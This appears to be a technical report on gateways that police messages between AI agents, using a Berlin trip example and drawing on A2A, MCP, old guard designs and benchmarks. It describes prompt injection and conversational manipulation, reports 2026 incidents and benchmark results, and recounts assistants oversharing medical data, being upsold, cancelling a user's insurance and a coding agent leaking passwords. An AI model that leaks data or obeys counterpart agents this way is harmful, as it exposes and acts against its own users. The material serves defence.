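# Gateways between AI agents: preventing unintended disclosure and manipulation by malicious agents

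## What an agent gateway does and the older ideas behind it

An agent gateway is an intermediary that reads the messages AI agents send each other and allows, changes, holds or blocks them under a policy. It is useful when agents that belong to different people do business together, as when a personal assistant deals with a shop's sales agent or an insurer's quoting agent, because neither side controls the other. A gateway normally protects one side. It is meant to prevent that side's private information from going where it should not, and to prevent the other side from steering the agent into acts its user never wanted.

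The agents in this report run on large language models (LLMs), programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. A chatbot only produces text, while an agent can also act by calling tools, which are functions such as "send email" or "charge card" that the software around the model carries out at the model's request. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a holiday, for which a model alone can write the best itinerary, but an agent can check the weather, buy the tickets and book the hotel.

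### One message, there and back

*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks a personal assistant to plan a trip to Berlin next month for under €2,000. The assistant can consult the user's calendar, contacts, financial records and health information, and it can send email and edit the calendar. To book anything, it has to talk to a travel company's agent, which the user does not control. That agent may be cooperative, self-interested or hostile, and these may be hard to tell apart in the first few messages.

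Suppose the assistant writes to the company that the traveller needs a room from the 15th to the 18th, will leave from a certain street address, and takes a certain medication. The message goes to the gateway first, which reads it along with which agent sent it, where it is going, and which task it belongs to. The gateway then applies its guardrails, which are individual checks made by a fixed rule or a model. If the message passes them all, the gateway sends it on unchanged. Otherwise, the gateway may replace the street address with "departing from the Paris area", which is an abstraction, a less specific statement that still serves the task. It may also hold the message while it asks the user whether the company should know about the medication, or block the message and return an error to the assistant.

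A check can also act earlier, between the user's stored data and the assistant. If a guardrail there makes the address less specific before the assistant reads it, the assistant has no street address to reveal. Abdelnabi and colleagues put their outgoing filter there.

The travel company's agent is an opaque agent, meaning the gateway has access only to the messages going into and out of it. Once the message is sent, the company may store the dates, sell them or pass them to a hotel, and nothing on the user's side can check what happened to them or take them back.

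The reply then arrives as prose listing hotels and prices, and the gateway has the same four options. It might turn "about 145 euros a night" into a price field and remove the sales talk. The assistant reads what remains and, if it accepts the offer, calls a payment tool. That call is the last chance to stop a mistake, but guardrails can check it only if the assistant is an instrumentable agent, meaning that its runtime lets them inspect and stop internal steps such as tool calls. If the assistant is a sealed product and pays by a route that bypasses the gateway, the gateway cannot detect the payment.

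### What A2A and MCP standardise

The best-known standard for the exchange between the assistant and the travel company is the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes it through four objects. An agent card is a file that gives an agent's identity, abilities, address and login method. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state, such as working, completed or waiting for input. A message consists of parts, each of which may be text, raw bytes, a web link or structured data. An artifact is whatever the task produced, here perhaps an itinerary. The protocol is designed to keep agents opaque, so a client gets the card, the task's identifier and its changes of state, but never the agent's tools, memory or plan. Version 1.0 was frozen in March 2026.

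The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects an agent to its tools. A host application contains the model, and a client inside the host connects to servers that offer tools, data and prompt templates. So the assistant might read the calendar through MCP and talk to the company through A2A. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* recommends this division. A tool has well-defined inputs and often responds once, whereas an agent reasons, keeps track of a longer exchange and negotiates. The Agentic AI Foundation has hosted both protocols since August 2026.

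In the current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), each request names its method and tool in the HTTP headers, the short labelled lines ahead of a web request's contents. Gateways can route and authorise requests directly from those headers, according to the MCP project (2026). The headers can show that an assistant is calling an email tool, but the recipient and text are in the body, so a gateway still has to read the body to judge whether the email discloses something it shouldn't.

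Both protocols fix the form of a message, but neither supplies a policy for deciding which facts a user wants a particular company to have. The Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), the revision before the current one, sets out principles such as obtaining the user's consent before sharing data or invoking a tool, but adds that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". A draft at the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards, goes further and says the specification has no normative security requirements at all. This is probably because only words in capitals bind implementers in the 2025 text, and the consent principles use a lower-case "must". The draft's claim seems too strong for the current version, which requires clients to check which server issued a login code. But a rule like that only establishes who is communicating and doesn't restrict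 what they may send.

A2A deliberately leaves the same gap. Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, argue that a generic task model cannot define every rule for commerce and finance, so A2A leaves such rules to extensions. One extension structures the checkout, and another carries proof that someone authorised the payment. A company can also sign its agent card, but Ghumare points out that the signature shows only that nobody has altered the card. Whether to trust the organisation behind the key is a separate decision. None of these mechanisms will enforce the €2,000 ceiling or the user's wish to keep health matters private until somebody writes those down as rules and puts a check where it can apply them.

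### Disclosure and manipulation

Disclosure means that the company learns something it did not need, such as the medication list. It can happen without an attacker. Abdelnabi and colleagues observe that LLM assistants tend to overshare even when nothing in their input pressures them to. For example, an honest travel agent may ask whether the traveller has any special requirements, and an assistant with access to the health records may reply with the whole medication list. A hostile company can get the same list deliberately by asking questions over many turns that each sound reasonable but together reveal it. The gateway cannot block all sharing of information, because booking a hotel requires giving dates and a place.

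Manipulation means that the counterpart's messages change what the assistant does, against the user's wishes. The counterpart may frame the situation with selective facts, invented urgency or misleading claims about what is available. It may also talk the assistant out of a constraint, such as by presenting a €2,900 package as the only sensible choice. In the worst case, it gets the assistant to use a tool for something outside the task, such as writing to the user's contacts.

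The two harms overlap, because one reason to manipulate an assistant is to get information out of it, but they need separate controls. An assistant could still volunteer the medication list even if incoming text were filtered perfectly, and the company could still sell the €2,900 package despite a perfect filter on outgoing text.

### Why free text is harder to filter than network traffic

The best-known kind of manipulation is prompt injection, text that an agent receives as data but follows as an instruction. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) showed that an attacker can do this without access to the user's conversation, by planting the text somewhere the model is likely to retrieve it. On the Berlin trip, the text could be in a hotel's description, so an honest travel agent may pass on an attack that the hotel wrote.

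Programmers have met a similar problem in SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Parameterised queries fix this by marking which part is command and which is data, so the database engine never executes the data. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, argues that LLMs allow no equivalent fix. The model receives one stream of text and predicts the next token, a word or a fragment of one, and nothing inside it enforces a line between instruction and data. Developers can train models to prioritise the real instructions, or label text that comes from outside. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, and David C thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever do more than that.

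A network firewall filters traffic by fields with fixed meanings, such as the source address or port number, so a rule that closes a port works no matter how an attacker words the contents. Free text has no such fields, and a filter that searches for known bad phrases fails because an attacker can keep rephrasing.

A further and probably deeper difficulty between agents is that the assistant cannot simply ignore the travel agent's requests. A model that reads a web page can reasonably be told to ignore any instructions in it. But a travel agent has legitimate reasons to ask for the travellers' names, a choice between two flights, or a deposit by Friday, and the assistant ought to comply with some of these requests. The assistant also cannot tell from the wording alone whether "This rate expires tonight" is pressure or plain fact.

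One response is to reject free text and require every reply to fit a structured protocol, a closed set of message fields with permitted types and values. Abdelnabi and colleagues think this is feasible for a narrow domain such as travel planning but impossible for a general search assistant, which has to read prose. Even a closed set of fields can leave room for a covert channel, which passes information through features of permitted traffic not meant to carry it.

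### The reference monitor and the guard

Security engineers had to deal with malicious participants in shared systems long before LLMs. Around 1970, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use one computer at the same time, and had to assume that some might be malicious. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported for an expert panel that commercial systems could not withstand a malicious user because their designers had planned only for accidents. The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt to use data or programs against a list of what that user may do.

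Engineers now usually give a reference monitor four requirements:

- It is non-bypassable: no path leads around it.
- It is always invoked, on every access and not merely on most.
- It is tamper-proof, so that an attacker cannot alter it.
- It is evaluable, meaning small and simple enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Complete mediation means that every message or action the policy covers passes the check. It depends on non-bypassability and constant invocation, and it is easily lost. If the assistant can also write to the hotel by ordinary email that bypasses the gateway, even careful checking of A2A messages cannot close that gap. Evaluability is the difficult requirement for agent gateways. A rule that compares a price with €2,000 meets it easily, but a guardrail that is itself a language model does not, because nobody can test the model on everything it might read.

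Anderson's panel also warned that a system built without security has little chance of gaining it by retrofit. That warning applies to agent gateways, which are retrofits, though they attempt less than the systems the panel criticised. A gateway leaves the assistant as easy to deceive as before and tries to control only what crosses the boundary.

From the late 1970s, military engineers built guards, devices that sit between a classified network and another network and decide what may pass. A firewall, which came about a decade later, typically limits traffic to certain services, for example by allowing email but not file sharing, whereas a guard checks the information inside the email. A guard also keeps a separate connection to each network, with no direct connection between them, so that only content it has checked crosses over. Its builders are supposed to demonstrate that it keeps working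 under attack and when parts of it fail. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* has adopted some of this caution by requiring every component to deny on error.

Early guards removed secrets from outgoing data, and later ones also checked incoming data. NATO's Information Exchange Gateway extends the idea to whole alliances. It translates between networks' formats, lets only intended information through, and protects its own equipment. Much of what guards check automatically is more structured than agent traffic, such as security labels, address lists, file formats, and digital signatures. One early email guard relied on a human reviewer to check ordinary prose. An agent gateway has to do much of that reviewer's work at machine speed, so it may provide less assurance than a guard.

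### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that translates source code, at a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write files in its directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user asked the compiler to write debugging output and gave the billing file's name as the destination. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing records were lost.

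The user had no permission to access that file, but the compiler did and used its permission on the user's behalf. Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from two sources and had no way to keep them separate. The solution was the capability, a token that both names a file and grants permission to use it. Users who must supply a capability can pass on only the access they already have.

The assistant arranging the Berlin trip is in the compiler's position. It holds the user's authority over email, calendar and money while it processes text from a company that has none of these. David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" because their confusion, unlike the compiler's, has no fix. The same article repeats a rule from a discussion between two developers that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it processes. Applied strictly, the rule would stop an assistant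 that has read the company's offer from paying for it, which is safe but leaves the user without a trip. A gateway can relax the rule by adding an independent policy check, which uses its own rules to decide whether an action is permitted, whatever the agents have approved. A €2,900 payment that breaks those rules then fails even if both agents have agreed to it.

### Contextual integrity

These ideas don't determine which facts the travel company should receive. Guards could rely on classification labels, but a private person's information has none. The usual starting point is contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It defines privacy as the flow of information according to the norms of its context, so sharing the same fact can be proper in one exchange and a violation in another. Whether a flow is proper depends on the sender, the recipient, the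 person the information is about, the kind of information, and the terms on which it is shared. A doctor may receive the medication list in confidence. A hotel kitchen may need to know that a guest has a food allergy. The travel company's sales agent needs the dates, perhaps the budget, and the word "adult" instead of an age.

This suits a gateway better than a list of secrets would, because the gateway already has information about the recipient and the task. But norms are hard to apply because they are mostly unwritten and people differ about them. For example, it is unclear whether the budget is private, since telling the company about the €2,000 limit helps it find a suitable package but also shows it how much it can charge.

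### Attack success rate and utility

People who test gateways mostly report two numbers, attack success rate and utility. Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that reach their goal, so if 3 attempts out of 100 extract the medication list, the rate is 3%. Utility is how well the agents still complete legitimate tasks with the guardrails on. Testers may measure it by counting finished bookings or by grading the plans. They need both numbers because a gateway that blocks every message has an attack success rate of zero but also stops the agents from booking trips.

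A low attack success rate can mislead in three ways. Attackers can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, the probability that at least one of twenty attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. The rate also counts only attacks, so it misses other disclosures, such as an assistant volunteering a medication list to an honest company. Finally, it depends on the attackers' skill. Anderson's panel made this point about the "tiger teams" that tried to break into the computers of the day, writing that when such a team fails, one can conclude only that "the security state of the system is unknown".

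## Choosing which threats to cover and where the gateway must sit

Before writing rules about data such as medication lists or budgets, a gateway's builders have to decide which kinds of harmful agent it should withstand, then put it where the relevant messages will pass. A filter that looks for stolen passwords is little use against a travel-booking agent that asks for more information than it needs.

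### Careless, self-interested, compromised and malicious agents

The travel company's agent might harm the user for several reasons. It may be careless, asking for more than it needs or forwarding the traveller's details to hotels that have no use for them. It may be self-interested, steering the user towards a €2,900 package over a €1,900 one because it works for the company. An outsider may have compromised an honest company's agent by stealing the agent's credentials or planting a prompt injection in something it reads. Or a malicious operator may have set the agent up to steal data or money from the start.

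Each of these threats needs different protection. Verifying the company's identity helps against a malicious stranger, but a compromised agent passes the same check because it has the right credentials. A self-interested agent may not be breaking any rule, and a human sales clerk would behave in much the same way.

The user's own assistant can also be careless, so a gateway has to guard against the agent it protects as well as the one it faces. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, reported a case that involved no attacker and no other agent. A coding assistant doing a routine code review could not find a configuration file, so it read all the variables set on the computer and leaked live passwords.

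### Incidents between agents in 2026

Several documented cases come from Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents. On 31 January 2026, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found that anyone online could read and change its database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database held authentication tokens for 1.5 million agents and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained access keys for OpenAI's services in plain text. A token is effectively an agent's proof of identity, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook*, so whoever holds one can act as that agent. Wiz also altered an existing post, showing that an outsider could put new text under an honest agent's name. Moltbook closed the holes within a few hours, but until then an agent that trusted a post because of its author had no protection.

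For *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) used a language model to classify 228,684 Moltbook posts from 28 January to 13 February. The model flagged 18.28% as harmful, but most of these fell into a category for manipulative rhetoric that the researchers think may be too broad. A more reliable figure is the 1.48% (3,378 posts) that contained explicit scams, attempts to steal credentials or instructions to run dangerous commands, because a security specialist reviewed that category by hand. Many of the malicious posts appeared in ordinary discussions of how to run an agent. One operator was probably behind a burst of 1,884 posts that carried a prompt injection, but 10a Labs did not measure whether any agent obeyed it. Some of the posters were people, since Moltbook could not distinguish them from models, but a malicious post poses the same risk to an agent whoever wrote it.

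A few weeks later, according to Sharma (2026), a malicious autonomous bot spent a week attacking the automated build systems of seven open-source targets. It ran its own code on at least four and stole a credential with write access to a popular project. The bot also tried to manipulate an AI code reviewer into committing malicious code, but the reviewer, which ran on Anthropic's Claude, recognised the attempt and refused, according to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*.

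Such refusals are encouraging but hard to rely on. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies, describes an agent that declined more than 14 variations of a request to spread hostile messages to other agents. But The Next Web also describes a prompt injection that succeeded in February against an AI tool that sorted bug reports for the coding product Cline. The attackers stole a publishing credential and released a rogue version of Cline that reached roughly 4,000 developers' systems in eight hours. In August, the OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026) recorded that researchers had manipulated agents in a Google software project into gaining extra privileges. Google has since patched the flaw.

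These cases all come from a social network or software development. The evidence about exchanges like the Berlin booking comes from simulation.

### Attacks in ordinary business dialogue

*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) is a benchmark of conversations between a user's assistant and a service provider's agent. It covers travel planning, real estate and insurance, with four fictional users in each domain. Each user has a task to delegate and private records, such as emails, medical history, bank transactions and a calendar. A language model simulates these records and the tools for acting on them. The assistant under test consults them while it deals with an external agent selling from a catalogue of 158 to 184 options. The external agent can attack only through conversation and cannot change the assistant's model or instructions.

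The benchmark contains 864 attacks, which a model drafted and the researchers checked by hand. Of these, 611 try to extract private information, which falls into three tiers:

- Unrelated data has no bearing on the task, such as details of the user's employer when the task is a holiday. It is the target of 34.4% of the privacy attacks.
- Related but private data is close to the topic, but the provider has no need for it. The dates of past trips are an example. It is the target of 29.3%.
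- Related and useful data is something the provider does need, but in less detail than the records contain. An insurer may need the rough value of someone's possessions but not an itemised list. It is the target of 36.3%, and an attack succeeds if the raw detail gets out where an abstraction would have done.

The other 253 are security attacks, which try to make the assistant do something the user did not want. Upselling makes up 60.9% of them. Another 24.5% try to get the assistant to cancel something the user already has, such as an appointment or an insurance policy, which Gomaa and colleagues call denial of service. The remaining 14.6% try to get the assistant to send harmful emails in the user's name.

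Gomaa and colleagues ran seven models as the assistant, with no gateway or other guardrail. GPT-5 judged every conversation against a prewritten list of the private passages and attack goals. The results for travel planning, the domain closest to the Berlin trip, were as follows.

| Assistant's model | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Security attacks that succeeded | Required parts of the plan completed (privacy runs) |
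|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5% | 55.3% | 96.6% |
| Grok 3 | 68.0% | 42.9% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | 32.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% | 4.4% | 95.2% |
| o3-mini | 53.4% | 17.7% | 75.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 32.5% | 2.2% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 19.0% | 83.1% |

Across all three domains, the four models that Gomaa and colleagues tested in full gave way to 64% of privacy attacks and 33% of security attacks on average. (The paper's headline ranges, 37–88% for privacy and 2–60% for security, mix these averages with the travel results.)

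Gomaa and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more, because the abilities that help a model personalise a plan also make it more likely to share information. The table supports this only loosely. Claude Sonnet 4 completed almost as much of the plan as GPT-5 but leaked in 33 percentage points fewer attacks, so a good plan doesn't require as much disclosure as GPT-5 made. Claude Sonnet 4 also resisted nearly all the security attacks in travel but gave way to more than half of the privacy attacks, which shows that an assistant can be hard to manipulate into harmful actions and still disclose too much.

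With Claude Sonnet 4 in the insurance domain, attacks succeeded more often when the data was more relevant to the topic: 94% for related and useful data, 83% for related but private data, and 58% for unrelated data. Medical information leaked in 96% of attempts in insurance and 50% in real estate. A fixed list of sensitive topics would work badly because an insurer may legitimately need some medical facts, while an estate agent almost never does.

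Gomaa and colleagues broke down GPT-5's results on security attacks by type. Depending on the domain, upselling succeeded in 48% to 66% of attempts, cancellations in 58% to 82%, and email attacks in 68% to 100%. The 100% figure comes from insurance and is based on very few attempts.

Gomaa and colleagues also read seven of the successful attacks closely. The external agent typically began with useful recommendations and asked for the private detail on the second or third turn, when much of the plan was ready. It often justified the request with an official-sounding requirement that it had made up, and the assistants never checked whether the requirement existed. In one conversation about sports equipment, the assistant supplied the dates, prices and shops of each purchase when it only needed to confirm that the traveller owned the gear. In another, the user had asked the assistant to assess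 their sports insurance and suggest improvements, but the assistant cancelled the cover. Seven conversations are too few to establish which of these tactics made the difference, and the researchers don't claim otherwise. But these attacks were very different from the planted commands that most prompt injection filters are designed to detect.

This makes motive a poor basis for a gateway's rules. A self-interested agent and a malicious one may send the same message about a premium package, and the gateway has no evidence of which one wrote it. A list of harms to prevent, whoever causes them, is more practical. For the Berlin trip, it might include sending the company more detail than the booking needs, spending over €2,000, cancelling anything the user already has, and using a tool for something outside the trip. The builders should also write down which threats they leave out. For example,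 an attacker with administrator access to the computer that runs the gateway can switch it off, so protection against that attacker must come from elsewhere.

### Three places to put a gateway

A gateway can sit at the edge of an organisation, at a hub between its own agents, or as hooks inside each agent's runtime. A hook is a point where the runtime pauses and passes the next step to a guardrail before carrying it out.

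| Placement | Who would normally run it | Who would write the policy | What it can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | Security or network team | The same team | Messages to and from outside parties | Everything that happens between internal agents |
| Hub | Team that runs the agent platform | That team, with the owners of the data | Messages that internal agents send through the hub | Steps inside each agent, and messages that skip the hub |
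| Runtime hooks | Developers or vendor of each agent | A central team, though each developer has to install the hooks | Tool calls, memory writes and messages, before they take effect | Any agent whose runtime has no hooks |

An edge gateway is the easiest to add because it needs no change to the agents. It is in the right place to keep the medication list from the travel company. It can enforce the spending limit only if the payment crosses the edge in a form the gateway can read. Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* describes a product of this kind, which an organisation's security administrators configure.

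A hub becomes useful once the assistant divides its work among other agents. Suppose it asks a calendar agent for free dates and a payments agent to pay the deposit. The calendar agent might answer with the full text of every appointment, including the medical ones, and an edge gateway would have no record of that exchange. A hub could reduce the answer to a list of free dates, but many messages would then depend on one system. At Moltbook, a message board rather than a gateway, a single database fault exposed every agent's token and private conversations.

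Hooks give the fullest view, since a guardrail can compare a payment with the €2,000 limit at the moment the assistant tries to make it. They also take the most work, because each agent framework needs its own integration. If a developer forgets a hook, the gap may go unnoticed. Hooks are also the weakest placement against a compromised agent, because an attacker who takes over the runtime can probably disable any check inside it. A gateway on a separate machine would keep working. It therefore seems sensible to use hooks for the most important actions, such as payments and emails, and to keep an edge gateway behind them for whatever they miss.

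The person planning the Berlin trip probably has no security team, so the company that provides the assistant would run the gateway and write most of its rules, while the user would set the budget and a few privacy preferences. This arrangement has a weakness if the provider earns commission from travel companies, because stricter rules could cost it money. If the trip is for work, the employer might run the gateway instead, and could then read the traveller's messages.

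### What opaque agents hide

Wherever the user's side puts its gateway, the gateway can't tell which other agents the travel company's agent consults, or even whether an AI is writing the messages. On Moltbook, 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million registered agents, and Wiz found that a person could post as an agent with one web request. An honest agent that forwards the traveller's details to twenty hotels may look the same from outside as a dishonest one that sells them, so the gateway has to judge each message by the harm the recipient could do by misusing it.

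An organisation's own agents can also be opaque if it buys a sealed assistant rather than one it can instrument. It makes that choice when it picks the assistant, well before anyone configures a gateway.

### How much leaks inside a system of agents

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured what an organisation misses if it checks only its agents' final outputs. It uses 1,000 scenarios, 250 each from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario has a task and a "vault" of sensitive fields, typically 29, of which the task requires about three. Two experts in each domain decided which fields were necessary. Any other vault field that appeared in a channel counted as a leak.

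Each scenario ran on five models, first with one agent doing all the work and then with a coordinator that delegated to a worker. El Yagoubi and colleagues discarded 21 incomplete runs, leaving 4,979 traces, or full records of a run. They identified seven channels through which data could escape, but measured only three at scale.

| Channel | Possible example from the Berlin trip | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
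| Final output | The itinerary the assistant presents | 27.2% of traces |
| Messages between agents | A request from the assistant to a payments agent | 68.8% of traces |
| Shared memory | Notes that several agents can read | 46.7% of traces |
| Tool inputs | A search sent to a hotel database | 62% to 86% by model, in a sample of 100 scenarios |
| Logs | The runtime's record of the assistant's reasoning | Higher than for tool inputs, in the same sample |
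| Tool outputs | The records a calendar tool returns | Demonstration only |
| Saved files | A stored copy of the booking form | Demonstration only |

El Yagoubi and colleagues found that 41.7% of all traces had a clean final output but contained something they shouldn't have in a message or the shared memory. An auditor who read only final outputs would have missed about 60% of the traces that leaked. Healthcare had the most hidden leaks, at 62.4% of its traces. Dividing the work among agents reduced leaks in the final output, which occurred in 43.2% of traces with a single agent. But 68.9% of traces leaked when messages and shared memory were counted along with the final output.

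Every model leaked more often in messages between agents than in final outputs, but the rates varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in 3.3% of final outputs and 28.1% of messages, GPT-4o in 17.2% and 76.8%, and Mistral Large in 47.5% and 96.2%. One explanation is that developers have trained models to be careful with what a user will read, and the models treat messages to other agents as private working notes.

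El Yagoubi and colleagues' results are much better evidence about careless agents than about malicious ones, because attacks made little difference to how often messages between agents leaked. Half of the scenarios contained no attack, and messages leaked in 69.3% of those, compared with 70.6% under weak attacks and 66.3% under strong ones. This breakdown rules out attackers as the explanation for the gap between the overall rate of 68.8% and the rates of 28% to 35% in a smaller test without attacks, although El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the gap to attackers elsewhere in the paper. The 79.9% success rate they report for attacks is also weak evidence of what the attackers added, because it counts any leak in an attacked run, including leaks that would have happened anyway.

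"Leak" also has a strict meaning here. A message between the coordinator and the worker counts as a leak if it shares more than necessary, even though both belong to the same organisation and no outsider receives the data. El Yagoubi and colleagues make this distinction and argue that surplus copies of data create risk, because a compromised agent or a careless log can expose them later. In the Berlin example, the agent that talks to the travel company could end up with the medical appointments in its context and disclose them in a careless reply.

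To detect leaks, El Yagoubi and colleagues searched for planted marker strings, then for patterns such as card numbers, and finally used a language model to recognise paraphrases, such as a statement that a patient is being treated for diabetes in place of the diagnostic code. They report that 82% of leaks were paraphrases that only the model caught. The exact share is uncertain because that figure is based on 226 detections, which is hard to reconcile with the more than 3,400 leaking traces. Still, on a separate test set, markers and patterns together found only 18% of the leaks, while the full method found 93%. The method also raised false alarms on 4.8% of harmless passages. A domain expert reviewed 100 of the detected leaks and agreed with 94.

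El Yagoubi and colleagues ran the AgentLeak tests between October 2025 and January 2026 on five models. These included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are several generations behind the models of December 2026, so the leak rates may well have changed. There is some reason to doubt that newer models fix the problem by themselves. GPT-5, which came out after all five, leaked data in 85% of ConVerse's privacy attacks across the three domains, although in those attacks an outside agent was trying to get the data.

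### Stopping leaks between agents

In a set of scenarios without attackers, El Yagoubi and colleagues found that an output filter cut leakage in final outputs from 48% to 1% but left leakage through internal channels unchanged at 31%. Instructing the agents to respect privacy cut final-output leakage to 19%, but internal leakage only fell to 29%.

They then built an interceptor, a set of hooks that checked messages between agents and anything written to shared memory. It masked every vault field that the receiving channel was not supposed to carry. In 120 scenarios on two agent frameworks, CrewAI and LangChain, internal leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, while leakage in final outputs stayed at about 8%. The agents completed 73.9% of tasks with the interceptor and 78.6% without it. In most of the lost tasks, the agents had a legitimate need to share the data.

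This trial is good evidence that hooks can catch leaks that an edge filter can't, but the 2.4% is probably a best case. The interceptor was given each scenario's list of sensitive and permitted fields, whereas a gateway in service would have to work out those lists for itself. Task success could also fall by much more than 4.7 percentage points if the rules are crude. In 50 further scenarios, El Yagoubi and colleagues tried settings that prevented agents from sharing any sensitive data, and task success dropped to between 35% and 65%.

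### Routes round the gateway

Complete mediation fails if information can travel by a path the gateway does not check. Four such paths are worth considering when deciding where to place the gateway.

The simplest way around the gateway is direct network access. If the assistant's computer can open its own connection to the internet, the assistant and any tool it runs can contact the travel company without the gateway. The assistant may do this only because a web request was the quickest way to get a price. A network rule can prevent this by blocking every outgoing connection except those through the gateway.

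Shared memory is harder to control because information can pass between agents without a message. For example, a calendar agent could write "clinic, 14th" in a shared notes file, and a week later a booking agent could read the file and mention the clinic to the travel company. In AgentLeak's test, every run that leaked through memory also leaked through a message or the final output, so checking those would have flagged each of these runs. But the check wouldn't have removed the copy left in memory, and the test used only two agents and short tasks, so that copy had little opportunity to resurface.

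Tool arguments, the values an agent passes to a tool, can carry data to a third party. An assistant looking for a hotel might send its search tool the traveller's whole profile when the tool needs only a city and two dates. The rates of 62% to 86% in AgentLeak suggest that this is common, and in over 65% of the sampled scenarios sensitive data escaped through tool inputs or logs while the final output contained none. A gateway that handles only A2A messages would miss all of these leaks, so it needs to cover tool calls as well, or the runtime needs hooks that do.

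Encryption can prevent a gateway from reading messages even when it sits in the right place. Most gateways handle ordinary web encryption by ending the encrypted connection themselves, reading the contents, and opening a new connection to the destination. That does not help if the agents encrypt the contents separately before putting them in the message. A2A also allows a message to include raw bytes or a web link, so a gateway may receive a file it can't open or a link to a page it hasn't read. The safe rule is to block whatever the gateway cannot read, but the travel company may have good reasons to want a passport scan encrypted. A builder who allows such exceptions should limit them to named recipients and purposes.

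### What a deployed gateway does by default

Google Cloud's Agent Gateway, in its outgoing mode, intercepts calls from an organisation's agents to tools, other agents and websites. It first checks the calling agent's platform-assigned identity and whether an access policy lets that agent reach the destination. It then looks for the destination in a registry of approved agents and tools. An unregistered destination needs a policy that names its address. If no policy matches, the gateway refuses the connection, so by default it blocks everything.

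The checks on content, by contrast, are optional. Google Cloud offers a scanner called Model Armor that looks for leaked data and prompt injection, and a separate feature that enforces rules written in plain language. If an administrator approved the travel company as a destination but turned on neither check, the gateway would pass the medication list without scanning it.

The gateway can carry both MCP and A2A traffic, but it also limits access rules by protocol, extracting request details for them only from MCP traffic. An administrator can therefore write a rule that lets the assistant use a calendar tool but not an email tool. The administrator cannot write an equivalent rule for the fields of an A2A message to the travel company, and has to rely on the optional content checks instead.

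The product also has an incoming mode, which the travel company could use to protect its own agent from customers' assistants. That mode has no registry and none of the access policies that govern outgoing calls. It can check incoming requests with Model Armor or the plain-language rules, but a single gateway cannot run both.

Microsoft's MCP Security Gateway is similarly strict about errors, denying a request when one of its components fails. Refusing unknown destinations and denying requests on failure are the easier defaults to set because they don't depend on what a message means. But neither would have stopped the attacks in ConVerse, where the assistant was talking to a provider it had good reason to contact.

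## Checking identity, routes and permission to act

A gateway can check some things without interpreting what a message means. It can authenticate the sender, verify the other agent's card, match the route against an allowlist, confirm that authority narrows each time one agent delegates to another, and compare the final action with the user's limits. These checks apply fixed rules to fields such as a key, an address or an amount, so persuasive wording doesn't affect them. But each check proves less than it may appear to, and problems usually arise when a builder relies on one check in place of the next.

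### Authenticating the sender

A2A relies on ordinary web security to identify the calling agent. Red Hat (2025) explains that an agent's identity belongs to the web connection, not the messages sent over it, so the calling agent puts its credentials in a header of each request. It gets those credentials outside the protocol, for example when the assistant's provider opens an account with the travel company. The receiving agent should therefore ignore any claim within a message to come from the company's head office.

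On the Berlin trip, the gateway first checks the assistant's own credential, so that another program can't send messages in the assistant's name. It then checks the certificate of the company's server, which ties the server to a domain name. For slow bookings, A2A lets the assistant register a web address where the company's agent can post updates hours later, but anyone who learns that address could post a false update. Ghumare recommends a separate secret for each registration, and the gateway should reject any update that lacks it.

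Someone with a stolen credential passes all of these checks, which is why the exposed Moltbook tokens were so dangerous. One defence is to tie a credential to the program that received it, so a copy is useless elsewhere. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) makes this a security goal for systems of agents, but adds that the protection is only as strong as the method used to identify the running program.

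Verifying an agent's identity doesn't establish what it may do. According to *Enterprise Implementation of A2A*, the protocol leaves that decision to each server's logic. In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn the A2A specification into a formal model with 37 states and 76 transitions. They then looked for attacks by participants who obey every rule, and found 11 weaknesses. One involves the identifier that groups a conversation's messages. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires servers to show each client only the tasks it may access, but Lotfi and colleagues found no equivalent rule for conversations. Another authenticated customer of the travel company who learned the identifier could add a task to the traveller's conversation and get an answer that draws on the traveller's details. The user's gateway can't fix the company's server,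 so it can only limit what the conversation contains.

### What a signed agent card proves

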